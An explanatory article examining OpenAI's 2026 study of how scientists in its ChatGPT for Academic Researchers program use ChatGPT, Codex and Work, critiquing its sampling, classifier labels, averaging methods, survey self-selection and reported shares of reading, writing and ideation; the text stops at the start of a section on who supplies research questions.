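# "Science at the Frontier": OpenAI's 2026 Study of How Scientists Use ChatGPT

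## What did OpenAI publish, and about whom?

*Science at the Frontier* (2026), by Chris Liao, Carl Shan and Aaron Chatterji, is OpenAI's study of how academic scientists use ChatGPT, its artificial intelligence (AI) assistant. It covers more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists, together with a survey. All participants belong to ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a program that gives verified academic scientists free access to OpenAI's models.

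"Science at the Frontier" starts from an economic question. Scientific progress drives growth and living standards, and many people hope AI will speed it up. Whether it does depends on which parts of research AI helps with. A bottleneck is a step that limits the pace of a whole project, however fast the other steps become. If AI speeds up writing while experiments take as long as ever, discoveries may arrive only slightly sooner. So Liao and colleagues look at where scientists use AI in their work, who supplies the ideas, and how often they return to the AI's output to have it explained, checked or changed.

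All three authors work for OpenAI, whose product they study, and they disclose this on the first page. Shan is at OpenAI, Chatterji is at Duke University and OpenAI, and Liao is at the University of California, Berkeley, and is a paid contractor for OpenAI. The paper is dated 6 November 2026, and OpenAI released it on its *Science at the Frontier* web page, which went up on 16 November. It was not published in a journal. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a China Science Daily article that relays a report from *Nature*, notes that the study has not been peer reviewed. This is common for a new economics paper, but it means that no outside referee has yet questioned its methods.

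### Messages from 1,819 scientists, answers from 251

The study has two sources of data. For one of them, OpenAI took messages that the 1,819 scientists had sent in the course of their work and ran them through a classifier, a language model that sorts messages into categories. OpenAI did not survey these scientists as a group. A message that the classifier labelled as concerning research counts as a "scientific message". The researchers saw only the labels, never the messages or ChatGPT's replies, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a summary by a Chinese technology outlet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports 580,186 scientific messages from 20 August through 22 September, or about 319 per scientist in 34 days.

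The survey is much smaller, with 251 respondents, all members of the program who chose to answer a questionnaire about AI. One of them skipped the question about future discoveries. The survey is the only source on time saved and on what scientists expect from AI. A chemist's message asking for help with a script doesn't show how long the script would have taken without help.

Two of OpenAI's headline percentages come from different sources that are easy to confuse. OpenAI states in one heading on its web page that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, and in the heading directly below that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The 68% is based on what scientists did in their ChatGPT messages, and the 98% on the opinions of 250 people. 智东西 attributes the 68% to "surveyed scientists" as well, but explains in the next sentence that a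 scientist had to send at least three messages about ideas to count, which a questionnaire could not establish.

In their abstract Liao and colleagues list four findings:

1. Reading and writing together make up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.
2. In ideation, which means exploring what to study and turning an idea into a research question, scientists often ask the AI to propose directions, but they typically bring the specific question or idea themselves and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it.
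3. Scientists follow up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and within the same kind of task they do so more often when the request takes more expertise.
4. Of the survey respondents, 98% expect AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, and the reason they cite most often is that research tasks get done faster.

The first three findings come from the messages and the fourth from the survey. Survey respondents also estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI. That estimate isn't in the abstract, but OpenAI included it in its announcement about enlarging the program, and EconoTimes reported it under the headline *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026).

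### The program

OpenAI launched the program on 29 July 2026. In its launch post, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the company promised free access to 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. A few institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris, already had access at launch.

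The entry conditions determined whom the study describes. Applicants in the first round had to be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers at a degree-granting university with a high level of research activity. University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a memo to the university's staff, says each applicant also had to be an author of a paper posted within the past three years on one of three preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review. Scientists who published only in journals could not apply, and neither could students, though a successful applicant could invite up to four students or collaborators from the same institution. For the round that opened in November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* help page requires only published research from the past three years in an eligible field.

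The seven fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, and physics. Liao and colleagues compare the same seven. Clinical medicine, psychology and the social sciences have no separate categories. Under the Oklahoma memo, staff must also keep protected health information out of the workspace, because the service does not comply with US medical privacy law. The messages therefore probably include little work on patient records, even from biologists who do a lot of it.

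Members of the first round got a workspace for 12 months, with higher usage limits than ordinary accounts, training, and help from specialists who know research work. The workspace covers three tools, and the study draws on messages from all of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* help page describes them roughly as follows:

- **ChatGPT**, in its ordinary Chat mode, answers questions and helps with brainstorming in conversation.
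- **ChatGPT Work** is an agent, meaning software that carries out a task of many steps by itself, and it produces finished documents, spreadsheets or presentations.
- **Codex** writes and debugs code, runs tests and works inside software projects.

OpenAI released Work on 9 July, less than three weeks before the program opened, and *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) advertised that Work could stay with a project for hours. Scientists whose messages date from late August had had little time to learn what to do with it. The program opened with the GPT-5.6 family, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 by the time the study came out.

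Under the terms, OpenAI does not by default train its models on what members share, but it reserves the right to study how they use ChatGPT, combine those records with publicly available data, and publish the findings in aggregate, with identities removed. The half of the study based on messages relies on that right, so members could be included without filling in anything.

### The lottery

Within two weeks, demand exceeded the number of seats available. On 10 August, OpenAI updated its launch post to report more than 13,000 first-wave applications. Each applicant could bring four colleagues, so the applications represented up to 65,000 seats. OpenAI put new applicants on a waitlist and announced a lottery among eligible applicants for the first 10,000 seats, about 15% of that maximum.

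A lottery chose the members from a pool of applicants who all wanted ChatGPT for research. The members may therefore differ from scientists at large in how much they use AI, how good they are at it and how much they expect of it. Such a difference between the people studied and the wider group of interest is called a selection effect, and choosing at random among applicants does not remove it.

A lottery could allow a comparison of winners with losers. Both groups wanted access and only one got it, so a later difference in papers finished or code released would be decent evidence of what the access did. The four findings describe what members did and what some members think, and none relies on such a comparison.

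By November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined the program. The 1,819 scientists in the message data amount to about 9% of that number, but the program was probably much smaller when they sent their messages.

### How the study differs from OpenAI's January report

OpenAI had published earlier figures on the subject in *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026), which used a random sample of anonymized ChatGPT conversations from all of 2025. It estimated that nearly 1.3 million people discuss advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT each week. Their weekly messages on those topics rose about 47% over the year, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. A prompt counted as advanced if it was oriented toward research and a competent answer required graduate-level or research-level expertise.

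In January, OpenAI's analysts inferred from messages which users were researchers. The 1.3 million could therefore include engineers in industry, doctoral students and amateurs with hard enough questions. For the new study, OpenAI checked who people were before looking at their messages. That makes it much safer to call them scientists, but it replaces a random sample of all users with a group of people who asked to join.

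The members also appear to be unusually heavy users. The scientists in the new study averaged about 66 messages per week, while the January totals come to between six and seven per person. The two counts differ somewhat, since the new one includes Work and Codex and any message about research, advanced or not, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

The January report mixes its statistics with profiles of enthusiastic users, including the mathematician Ernest Ryu and the physicist Alex Lupsasca, who both later joined OpenAI. It ends with requests to the US government. The November study is written like an economics paper, with an abstract, citations and an early warning about bottlenecks.

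### What OpenAI stands to gain

On 16 November, the day OpenAI released the study, its announcement *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the program's target from 100,000 researchers to as many as 200,000. Applications for 50,000 new grants were to open on 23 November, first come, first served. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so the round has room for 150,000 people. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers. It also replaced the ChatGPT Pro subscription that pilot members had received with the cheaper Plus, saying that most of them would have stayed within the Plus limits.

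OpenAI sells the same kind of seats it is giving away. The new grants run for up to 12 months, after which a laboratory that has built its routines around ChatGPT will have to pay, win another grant or do without. OpenAI also markets products specifically for scientific research, including GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model for research organizations. A finding that scientists work nearly twice as fast with AI is useful for selling the seats and these products.

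The study is also useful to OpenAI in lobbying the federal government. In the January report, OpenAI asked the government to set up a "National Frontier AI Access Allocation", which would give researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofit institutions access to advanced AI much as they now get telescope time. OpenAI would be an obvious supplier. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), an exclusive from an outlet that has a licensing agreement with the company, covered the request alongside the usage figures.

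OpenAI's interest in the results does not make the numbers wrong. "Science at the Frontier" includes some findings unfavorable to the product. The most common difficulty, named by 45.4% of survey respondents, was the time it takes to check and correct the AI's output. OpenAI's interest probably affects the survey more than the message counts, since respondents were judging a product they had requested and were getting free, in a questionnaire from the company that gave it to them. But outside researchers cannot check the message counts, including the 68% figure, because OpenAI holds the messages and has promised to publish only aggregates.

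## How were the messages and survey answers turned into figures?

### Which scientists, and which weeks

The 1,819 scientists came from the program's summer pilot, which had 10,000 seats in its first cohort. If all of those seats were filled by late August, the sample would be about 18% of members. The count leaves out members who sent no research messages, because their share of research messages about writing, for example, can't be calculated. The figures therefore describe only scientists who used ChatGPT for research, and can't be used to estimate how many people with free access did so.

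The window opened on 20 August, ten days after OpenAI announced the lottery, so scientists who got their seats that way were new to the program. Their first weeks may understate how much they use ChatGPT a year later. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's earlier study of consumer accounts, found that people sent more messages per day the longer they had been using ChatGPT, partly because the models improved and partly because users slowly discovered new uses. It is also possible that new users try the tool on everything at first and then use it less.

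Thirty-four days is also too short to average out seasonal changes in academic work. Many universities start term in late August or September, and earth scientists just back from summer fieldwork have new data to analyze.

Liao and colleagues split the scientists into the seven fields and three age groups (18–29, 30–39, and 40 and older) because research tasks differ between fields, and experience and responsibilities may affect how people use AI. Age is only a rough measure of experience. The youngest group probably includes many invited students, and the oldest includes both new associate professors and people about to retire. OpenAI had better information about the scientists' fields than a chatbot company usually has about its users, because it required applicants to verify their affiliation and describe their current research.

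If the scientists were split evenly, there would be about 260 in each field and about 600 in each age group. Splitting them by both field and age would give 21 groups of about 87 people, and the real groups are surely uneven. A claim about young mathematicians, for example, would be based on few people.

### How a message gets its label

A classifier of this kind works from written instructions that define each category, usually with examples. The 2025 study describes OpenAI's machinery in detail, and two of its authors, Chatterji and Shan, also wrote the new one. In 2025 it worked like this:

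1. A tool called Privacy Filter removed names and other personal data from the messages.
2. The system added the ten preceding messages of the conversation as context. "10 more" means nothing alone, but it is clear enough after a request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.
3. It cut each message off at 5,000 characters, because long texts can make the labels less consistent.
4. GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, read what was left and chose a category.

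Liao and colleagues had newer models available and may have changed any of these steps. If they kept the 5,000-character cut-off, it would matter a lot for scientists, because that is roughly 800 words, less than the introduction of many papers. If a physicist pasted in a whole manuscript with the request underneath, the classifier would receive the opening of the manuscript but not the request.

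For the new study, OpenAI had to decide at least whether each message concerned research and, if so, which research activity it belonged to. The first decision was harder for Google's economists. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) used about 15 million anonymized interactions with Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. One classifier removed educational use and everything unrelated to work. A filter then kept only the occupations in which research is concentrated. Those occupations also include many non-scientists, so the team built another classifier to identify the scientific uses.

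OpenAI already knew that the users it studied were scientists, so it did not have to infer their occupations. It still had to separate their messages about research from their other messages. The two can be hard to tell apart because a chemist preparing a lecture on catalysis uses much the same words as one planning an experiment on it.

For the second decision, OpenAI could start from its launch post for the program, where a chart sorted scientific requests from 21 June to 20 July by stage of research and by product. The survey used eight research activities, including writing research software and managing research.

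### How often are the labels wrong?

Neither the abstract nor the coverage by EconoTimes and 智东西 gives an error rate for the 2026 classifiers. OpenAI tested similar classifiers in its 2025 study, in which Chatterji and colleagues compared them with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share for research. They report that the classifiers' labels correlate highly with those of people given the same instructions.

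The blog review Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* is less impressed. It points out that the test used only 149 conversations, and that the human judges often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on the topic of a conversation had a kappa of 0.46. Kappa measures agreement beyond luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

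A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two judges would pick the same topic 20% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.46 means they agreed on about 57% of conversations. When people disagree that much, a classifier can't be right in any strong sense, because there is often no settled answer for it to match.

The boundaries between research activities are also unclear. A scientist who asks for a summary of five papers for the background section of a sixth is both reading and writing. These are the two largest activities, at 27.7% and 26.9% of the average scientist's messages according to EconoTimes, and the shares are so close that their order means very little. Their combined share of more than half is much more reliable, because mistaking one activity for the other doesn't change the sum.

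Misclassified messages can distort the figures for small categories more than those for large ones. EconoTimes reports that requests for end-to-end autonomous research, in which the AI would carry out a project from start to finish, made up 0.4% of messages. If a classifier wrongly gave this label to 4 of every 1,000 ordinary messages, the figure would be 0.4% even if nobody had made such a request.

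The finding that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop ideas has a similar weakness, because it counts anyone with at least three messages about ideas. If the classifier mislabels 1% of messages as ideation, a scientist who sent 319 research messages (the average) and never asked about ideas would have about three mislabeled messages. If the errors are random, that scientist has roughly a 62% chance of being counted among the 68%. The same error rate would raise ideation's share of messages by at most one percentage point.

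The real error rate may be far lower than 1%. Many of the scientists probably sent fewer than 319 messages, since a few heavy users can raise an average. But because the ideation label has no published accuracy figure, the 68% is less trustworthy than the shares for reading and writing.

WildChat would also be a weak test for the new study because it contains conversations from the general public, few of which are likely to concern gene regulation or lattice gauge theory. And one of the new findings depends on how much scientific expertise a request calls for, which a human judge without training in the field would find hard to rate.

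### Why "the average scientist"?

To find what percentage of messages concerned a task such as writing, Liao and colleagues calculated each scientist's own share and then averaged those shares. This is why they write in the abstract about "the average scientist's scientific messages". Every scientist counts equally in this average, whereas pooling all 580,186 labelled messages would have given more weight to scientists who sent more of them.

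The two methods can give very different answers. In this invented example, two scientists send 1,000 messages between them:

| | Messages | On writing | Share on writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist A | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Scientist B | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Both, pooled | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Average of the two shares | | | 50% |

The pooled figure is close to A's habits because A sent nine times as many messages. In a study of how scientists work, a few people who spend all day debugging with Codex could similarly make science look like mostly programming. Averaging over people prevents this by giving each person equal weight.

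Giving every scientist equal weight has drawbacks too. Someone who sent five messages counts as much as someone who sent 2,000, although five messages are weak evidence of a person's habits. The "average scientist" may also resemble no actual scientist. Neither scientist in the table, for example, used half of their messages for writing. And the published shares can't be converted back into message counts. Multiplying 26.9% by 580,186 gives about 156,000, but the true number of writing messages could be well above or below that.

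The 2025 study found that writing made up about 40% of work-related messages. It sampled messages in proportion to their volume, so heavy users counted more. Scientists may well use ChatGPT less for writing than other workers do, but part of the gap between 40% and 26.9% could come from differences in averaging and in how writing was defined.

Either way, the unit is a message, and the amount of work requested in a message varies greatly. A request that replaces an afternoon of coding counts as one message, and so does a request for a better synonym. According to the launch post, nearly 7% of requests from the top fifth of researchers by AI use in each field were for tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four hours or more, against 3.5% among the rest. Shares of messages are therefore a poor guide to shares of time or benefit. The follow-up rate, which EconoTimes puts at 31.8%,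 is also an average over scientists.

### The survey

The survey had 251 respondents, and most of the people who could have answered didn't. The response rate was about 2.5% if OpenAI invited all 10,000 seat holders, or about 14% if it invited only the 1,819 scientists in the message data. 许 describes the 251 as part of the 1,819, while 智东西 calls them participants in the pilot, which leaves open whether OpenAI also had their messages.

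Answering the questionnaire took time and some interest in the subject, unlike being included in the message data. People who had found ChatGPT useless had less reason to respond, so the survey probably overrepresents satisfied users, even within the program.

OpenAI asked several kinds of question, and the percentages they yield don't all mean the same thing:

- **Discovery.** Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how long it would take with AI. The headline 98% is 244 of 250 people, and it includes those who expected only a small gain.
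- **Time.** The overall ratio of 1.9 averages respondents' estimates over the eight research activities, and nobody timed any work.
- **Constraints.** Respondents could pick up to three things that limit their research, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Limited time or staffing came first, at 51.8%.
- **Reasons.** Respondents explained their expectations in their own words, and OpenAI extracted 367 reasons from 224 answers.

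智东西 reports that 52% of the reasons people gave, or about 191 reasons, concerned finishing research tasks faster. The share of people who mentioned speed may be different, because one person could give several reasons. If nobody gave the same reason twice, 191 of the 224 people who wrote an answer mentioned speed, or 85%. The true share could be anywhere between 52% and 85%, depending on how OpenAI split up long answers.

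The survey is large enough for rough statements about the whole group. With 250 people chosen at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Breakdowns by field are much less precise. Seven equal fields would have about 36 respondents each, so one person would change a field's result by almost three points, and a result of 30% would have a margin of about 15 points. These margins account only for random sampling error, not for any bias from respondents choosing to take part.

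### Who is missing?

The selection effect began when scientists applied for access. Members then had to use ChatGPT for research and, for the survey, answer questions about AI. For these reasons, EconoTimes cautions that the results may not reflect scientists outside the program. 许, citing *Nature*, reports a similar objection from researchers, that the participants were already interested in AI.

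In the study's abstract, Liao and colleagues only sometimes specify which scientists they mean. They say at the start that their scientists were enrolled in the program, and they attribute the 98% to "survey respondents". In between, they just say "scientists", and a reader who meets one of those sentences alone could easily take it for a statement about scientists in general.

Self-selection could have inflated the 98%. Suppose that only 80% of 10,000 members expected faster discovery, and that 3% of these optimists answered the survey but only 0.3% of everyone else did. The survey would then have 240 responses from optimists and 6 from others, giving the published figure of 97.6%. But this example assumes that optimists were ten times as likely to answer, which is a large difference. It would be surprising if most members were pessimists. The larger distortion probably arose earlier, from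 scientists who never applied, and the survey contains no information about them.

Selection affects the message findings less, though some more than others. Members probably use ChatGPT more than their colleagues, so figures for the amount of use will be too high for scientists in general. Their split of messages between reading, writing and coding may be more typical, although enthusiasts may also give ChatGPT harder work. Selection is even less likely to have produced the finding that scientists follow up more often on requests that take more expertise. That finding compares requests within the same kind of task, so a more unusual kind of selection would be needed to create it.

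First-round applicants needed a recent preprint, which also complicates comparisons between fields. Posting preprints is routine in mathematics and physics but less so in chemistry, so the chemists in the program may be less typical of their field than the mathematicians are of theirs. A difference between the two groups could reflect who was eligible as much as how the fields work.

### What the privacy rules protect, and what they cost

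Scientists have a particular reason to care who reads their ChatGPT messages, which may contain unpublished results, grant proposals or ideas that a rival could develop first. Removing personal data doesn't help much, because an idea for an experiment is just as valuable without its owner's name.

Limiting what the researchers see protects members' ideas. A label such as "writing" doesn't reveal what a manuscript says, and even the most detailed classifier applied to messages in the 2025 study had only 333 categories, far too few to reveal an idea. By default, OpenAI also doesn't train on members' data, which addresses a separate fear that one scientist's idea might appear in an answer to another. Neither rule keeps the text off OpenAI's servers, so members still have to trust the company with it.

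Critics cited by 许 object that this prevents anyone from checking the labels by hand. If the classifier systematically mistook requests to polish a hypothesis for requests to polish a sentence, the published averages would still look normal.

There are ways to reduce this drawback. Chatterji and colleagues released labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages so that others could examine how their classifiers behaved. They also note that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, hand-checked a small sample of conversations to test its own classification system. For scientific messages, OpenAI could ask some members to donate conversations about work they have already published, and have specialists in each field label them without seeing the classifier's answers. A few hundred such messages per field would give a usable error rate for common activities, though rare ones like autonomous research would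 need many more.

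## What do the scientists use ChatGPT for?

The scientists use ChatGPT mainly for reading and writing. According to EconoTimes, reading and knowledge acquisition make up 27.7% of the average scientist's scientific messages, and writing and communication make up 26.9%. Both categories probably cover more than reading and writing papers. The first would include a biologist's general question about how a statistical test works, and the second presumably includes talks, posters and replies to referees.

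智东西 mentions four more activities. The table's descriptions of all six are based on the ordinary meaning of their names, and its example requests are hypothetical because OpenAI published no messages.

| Activity | What it covers | A request of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and knowledge acquisition | Finding and understanding what others already know | "Where do these five papers disagree about soil carbon?" |
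| Writing and communication | Drafting, editing and presenting | "Cut this abstract to 200 words but keep the second result." |
| Ideation | Exploring what to study and forming a research question | "What could a small lab find out about this enzyme in a year?" |
| Research software | Writing and repairing code | "This script crashes when a sensor file is empty. Fix it." |
| Analysis of evidence and theory | Working out what data or an argument shows | "Does this proof still hold if the function isn't continuous?" |
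| Research management | Organizing people, money and schedules | "Turn these meeting notes into a work plan for three students." |

Some work fits more than one row. In a grant application, for example, the research plan is writing, but the budget looks more like management. According to 許, more than a quarter of the scientists also used AI to evaluate manuscripts, which could count as reading, analysis or a separate activity.

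About 45% of messages are for something other than reading or writing. Neither EconoTimes nor 智东西 breaks this down by activity. If OpenAI sorted the messages into the same eight activities as in its survey, the other six average less than 8% of messages each, under a third of writing's share.

Most of the scientists can use ChatGPT for something that makes up only a small share of their messages. For example, 68% used it for ideation, but sending three messages about ideas, less than 1% of the average scientist's total, was enough to be counted in that group.

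### Where reading fits into research

*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) divides up scientific work quite differently. It takes the 14 standard roles that journals use to list what each author contributed to a paper and groups them into six kinds of work: ideation, data and coding, execution, writing, funding and resources, and coordination.

Journals don't credit a co-author for reading the literature, although the rest of the work depends on it. Reading is the most common use of ChatGPT in OpenAI's study, at 27.7%, and it serves every stage of a project. A chemist who asks what is known about a catalyst may be looking for an idea, planning an experiment or filling a gap in an introduction, and all three would be labeled "reading". It is therefore hard to tell from this figure which part of research ChatGPT speeds up, and so whether it relieves a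 bottleneck.

Execution is a large part of many scientists' work, but ChatGPT can only partly take it on. It can help plan an experiment and analyze the result, but someone still has to grow the cells or drill the ice core. The shares therefore describe what scientists bring to ChatGPT, which may differ greatly from how they spend their working week. A biologist, for example, may spend four days a week at the bench and send messages only on the fifth, when writing up.

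OpenAI's data also leave out scientists' use of other AI tools. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialized models for predictions and data generation in their own fields, and general assistants for analysis, coding and manuscripts. If a structural biologist predicts protein shapes with a dedicated model, OpenAI's data don't include that work, except perhaps a question about how to interpret the output.

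### ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI's launch post for the program breaks down use by product from 21 June to 20 July 2026, before the program began. Reading accounted for more than 35% of scientists' research requests to ChatGPT, and writing for more than 30%. Software accounted for nearly 30% of Codex use. OpenAI says ChatGPT helps scientists question ideas, learn, form hypotheses and communicate, while Codex helps them carry out research and do formal analysis.

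Nearly 30% of Codex use was for software, so more than 70% was for something else, which is surprising for a tool that OpenAI built for programmers. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, a group of OpenAI and university economists, explains that Codex can also inspect files, run commands and create or change documents. For example, an earth scientist can point it at a folder of satellite images and ask how a coastline has moved. Codex may write a program to find out, but the request could fairly be labelled "analysis" because the scientist wanted to learn about the coastline. The study also found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside software development.

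Some of the software work is maintenance. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report from July 2026, describes scientists using coding agents to modernize programs for genomics and other data-heavy fields. Many widely used research tools began as code that a small academic team wrote to go with a paper. Updating such a tool helps everyone who depends on it but rarely leads to another paper, which may be why scientists hand the work to agents. OpenAI's launch post also gives the example of the physicist Rogerio Jorge, whose team uses AI to develop open-source software for designing fusion devices.

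The products' uses overlap. The launch post also describes how the computer scientists Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye used the model GPT-5.5 Pro to develop a proof about high-dimensional geometry problems, which they then checked and refined. OpenAI associates this kind of formal analysis with Codex, but a mathematician can also do it by discussing the argument in ordinary chat. The agent ChatGPT Work adds to the overlap, since OpenAI suggests using it to find funding, review literature and draft manuscripts.

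### Requests for a whole project

Scientists asked for autonomous research from start to finish in only 0.4% of messages. This category depends on how many stages of research the scientist hands over at once. It would presumably include "Use this public dataset to find out whether warmer nights reduce rice yields, and write the paper," but not "Run this regression and plot the result" or an order to rewrite an entire software package, even if the agent needed all night for it.

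For someone who sent the average 319 messages, 0.4% is about one message in five weeks. Scientists in the program rarely asked for a whole project at once, but they may still have let the AI do most of one. A physicist could ask for a literature review, a simulation, an analysis and a draft on separate days, and none of these requests would count as autonomous research.

The figure is also low because it counts messages. An agent may work for hours without another message once it has its instructions, while a scientist revising a paragraph with ChatGPT can easily send ten. Even a laboratory that ran many autonomous projects would send few messages about them. The 0.4% is decent evidence that scientists seldom made such requests in August and September 2026, but it is weak evidence of how much research AI was doing for those who did.

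### Shares of messages, time and value

The same problem affects every share in the study, and OpenAI's data from June and July give an idea of its size. Tasks of four hours or more made up nearly 7% of requests from the fifth of scientists who used AI the most, and 3.5% of requests from everyone else.

Suppose that each of these large tasks would take a person exactly four hours, and that all other requests would take ten minutes on average. The ten minutes is a guess, but the result is instructive:

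| Per 100 requests | Large tasks | Hours in large tasks | Hours in other requests | Large tasks' share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of users | 7 | 28 | 15.5 | 64% |
| Other scientists | 3.5 | 14 | 16.1 | 47% |

On these assumptions, 7% of the requests account for almost two-thirds of the work. If large tasks are mostly coding and analysis, as they probably are, reading and writing could make up more than half of the messages but well under half of the work that scientists hand over. Counting messages also inflates writing's share because scientists send more follow-ups about it than about any other activity, and each follow-up, such as "make it shorter", counts as another message.

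OpenAI compared heavy users with others in the same field, so the gap between 7% and 3.5% can't be explained simply by computer scientists being heavy users with big coding jobs. But the post's text doesn't define heavy use. If OpenAI measured it by the amount of computing rather than the number of requests, large tasks would push people into the top fifth, and the comparison would be partly circular. The four hours are also an estimate, and nobody timed a person doing the same task.

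Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold between the start and middle of 2026. Most individual Codex users are probably not scientists. As tasks grow, message counts become a worse measure of work. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study of how researchers use the company's assistant Claude, counts sessions instead. This keeps a request and its corrections together, but a session can last anywhere from a minute to a day.

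Value is harder to measure than time. A chemist may save months by learning from one short answer that another group has already tried the planned experiment, while an agent may work all night on a program that nobody ever runs. These cases can't be distinguished by counting messages or hours, and OpenAI's researchers, who saw only labels, could not follow a request to its result.

### Differences between fields and ages

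Mathematicians and biologists probably don't use ChatGPT in exactly the same way. Liao and colleagues compare use across the seven fields and three age groups, but none of the four findings in their abstract is a difference between groups. 智东西 reports differences between fields in how much respondents expect from AI, but none in what scientists use it for. These omissions are weak evidence that the differences in use are modest, since the abstract would probably mention a dramatic one.

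Small differences between groups wouldn't mean much. The share of messages about writing must vary a good deal from one scientist to the next. If its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, were 20 percentage points and the groups were equal in size, two fields would have to differ by about 3.5 points, and two age groups by about 2.3, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even then, some differences between fields would pass this test by luck. Seven fields form 21 pairs, which makes 168 comparisons across eight activities, and about eight of those would pass even if all fields were identical.

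A real difference can also be too small to matter. Five percentage points of 319 messages is 16 messages, or about three a week. A gap of ten points or more would be hard to explain by chance and would mean noticeably different habits.

Even a large gap between fields could come partly from how the classifier labels requests. When a mathematician pastes in a lemma from a published paper and asks why it is true, the request could count as reading, because it is about a paper, or as analysis of theory, because the answer is a proof. A biologist's question about a published experiment is more clearly reading. If the classifier tended to label requests like the mathematician's as analysis, the study would undercount reading in mathematics.

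Comparing age groups has a different problem, because job duties vary with age. Scientists over 40 are more likely to run a laboratory, apply for grants and comment on other people's drafts. If they sent more messages about writing, their duties would explain it at least as well as their age. Some fields may also have older scientists than others, so a difference between age groups could reflect a difference between, say, computer science and earth science.

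### Why the June and July figures don't show a trend

In OpenAI's data from early summer, reading and writing made up more than 65% of scientists' requests to ChatGPT. In the new study, they make up 54.6% of messages. This difference does not necessarily mean that scientists moved on to more technical work within two months.

The difference between the 65% and 54.6% shares for reading and writing may not reflect any change in how scientists use ChatGPT or Codex. The 65% is for ChatGPT alone, while the 54.6% also includes Codex, where reading and writing are probably much rarer. For example, if they make up 65% of a scientist's ChatGPT messages and 15% of the scientist's Codex messages, and a fifth of all the messages go to Codex, the combined share is 55%, almost exactly the published figure.

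The two periods also covered different people. Nobody in the June and July data was using one of the program's seats yet, so OpenAI must have identified scientists in some other way. The later group had free access with higher limits, which makes it easier to try a large task. ChatGPT Work existed for only the last 12 days of the earlier period. The earlier period also fell in the summer break, while the later one ran into the start of term. It is unclear whether the earlier percentages weight each scientist equally, as the new ones do, or each request equally.

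The January report is even less comparable. Axios writes that most scientists and engineers in it used ChatGPT for writing and communication, and that the smallest share used it for analysis and calculations. These figures are shares of people, whereas the new ones are shares of messages. The January report also drew on ChatGPT conversations, so it probably missed calculations that scientists ran in Codex. Writing ranked first in that report and reading ranks first in the new one, but reading's lead is only 0.8 percentage points, which is too small to draw conclusions from.

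Members of the first round keep their seats for 12 months, so OpenAI could measure a real trend by running the same classifier on their messages next summer and reporting each product separately.

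## Who comes up with the research ideas?

The scientists supply most of the ideas themselves, but many also ask ChatGPT what to study. Of the 1,819 scientists, 68%, or about 1,240, sent at least three ideation messages in the 34 days. These scientists used ChatGPT at some point while developing a research question, but they did not necessarily get their ideas from it. البيان's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026), an Emirati newspaper article, describes the group as using ChatGPT to generate and improve new research ideas, but the 68% also includes any scientist who only asked ChatGPT to find holes in their own hypothesis.

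### Why three messages?

Liao and colleagues presumably set a minimum of three messages to exclude people who mentioned an idea once in passing. The minimum is easy to meet, since one short conversation can be enough: "What don't we know yet about how lichens survive drying out?", "Which of those could I test cheaply?", "Tell me more about the second one."

A lower minimum could only raise the figure, and a higher one could only reduce it. The size of the change depends on how ideation messages are spread among the scientists, but a simple assumption gives a rough idea. Suppose that the chance of sending one more ideation message is always the same, however many a scientist has already sent. For 68% of scientists to reach three messages, that chance must be about 88%. Other thresholds would then give these figures:

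| Minimum number of ideation messages | Scientists who reach it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 68% (the published figure) |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 28% |

Scientists surely vary more than this. Some never discuss ideas with ChatGPT and others do it every day, so fewer than 88% would send at least one message about ideas and more than 28% would send at least ten. Most of these scientists therefore probably count as using ChatGPT for ideation if the minimum is about five messages or fewer, but they might not if it is ten.

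Heavy users also reach the three-message minimum more easily, since three messages are 15% of the total for someone who sent 20 and 0.15% for someone who sent 2,000. But a chemist who chose a question in June and spent September in the laboratory would have had little reason to ask for ideas during the study. Over a whole year, more than 68% would probably send three messages asking for ideas.

### Who supplies the question

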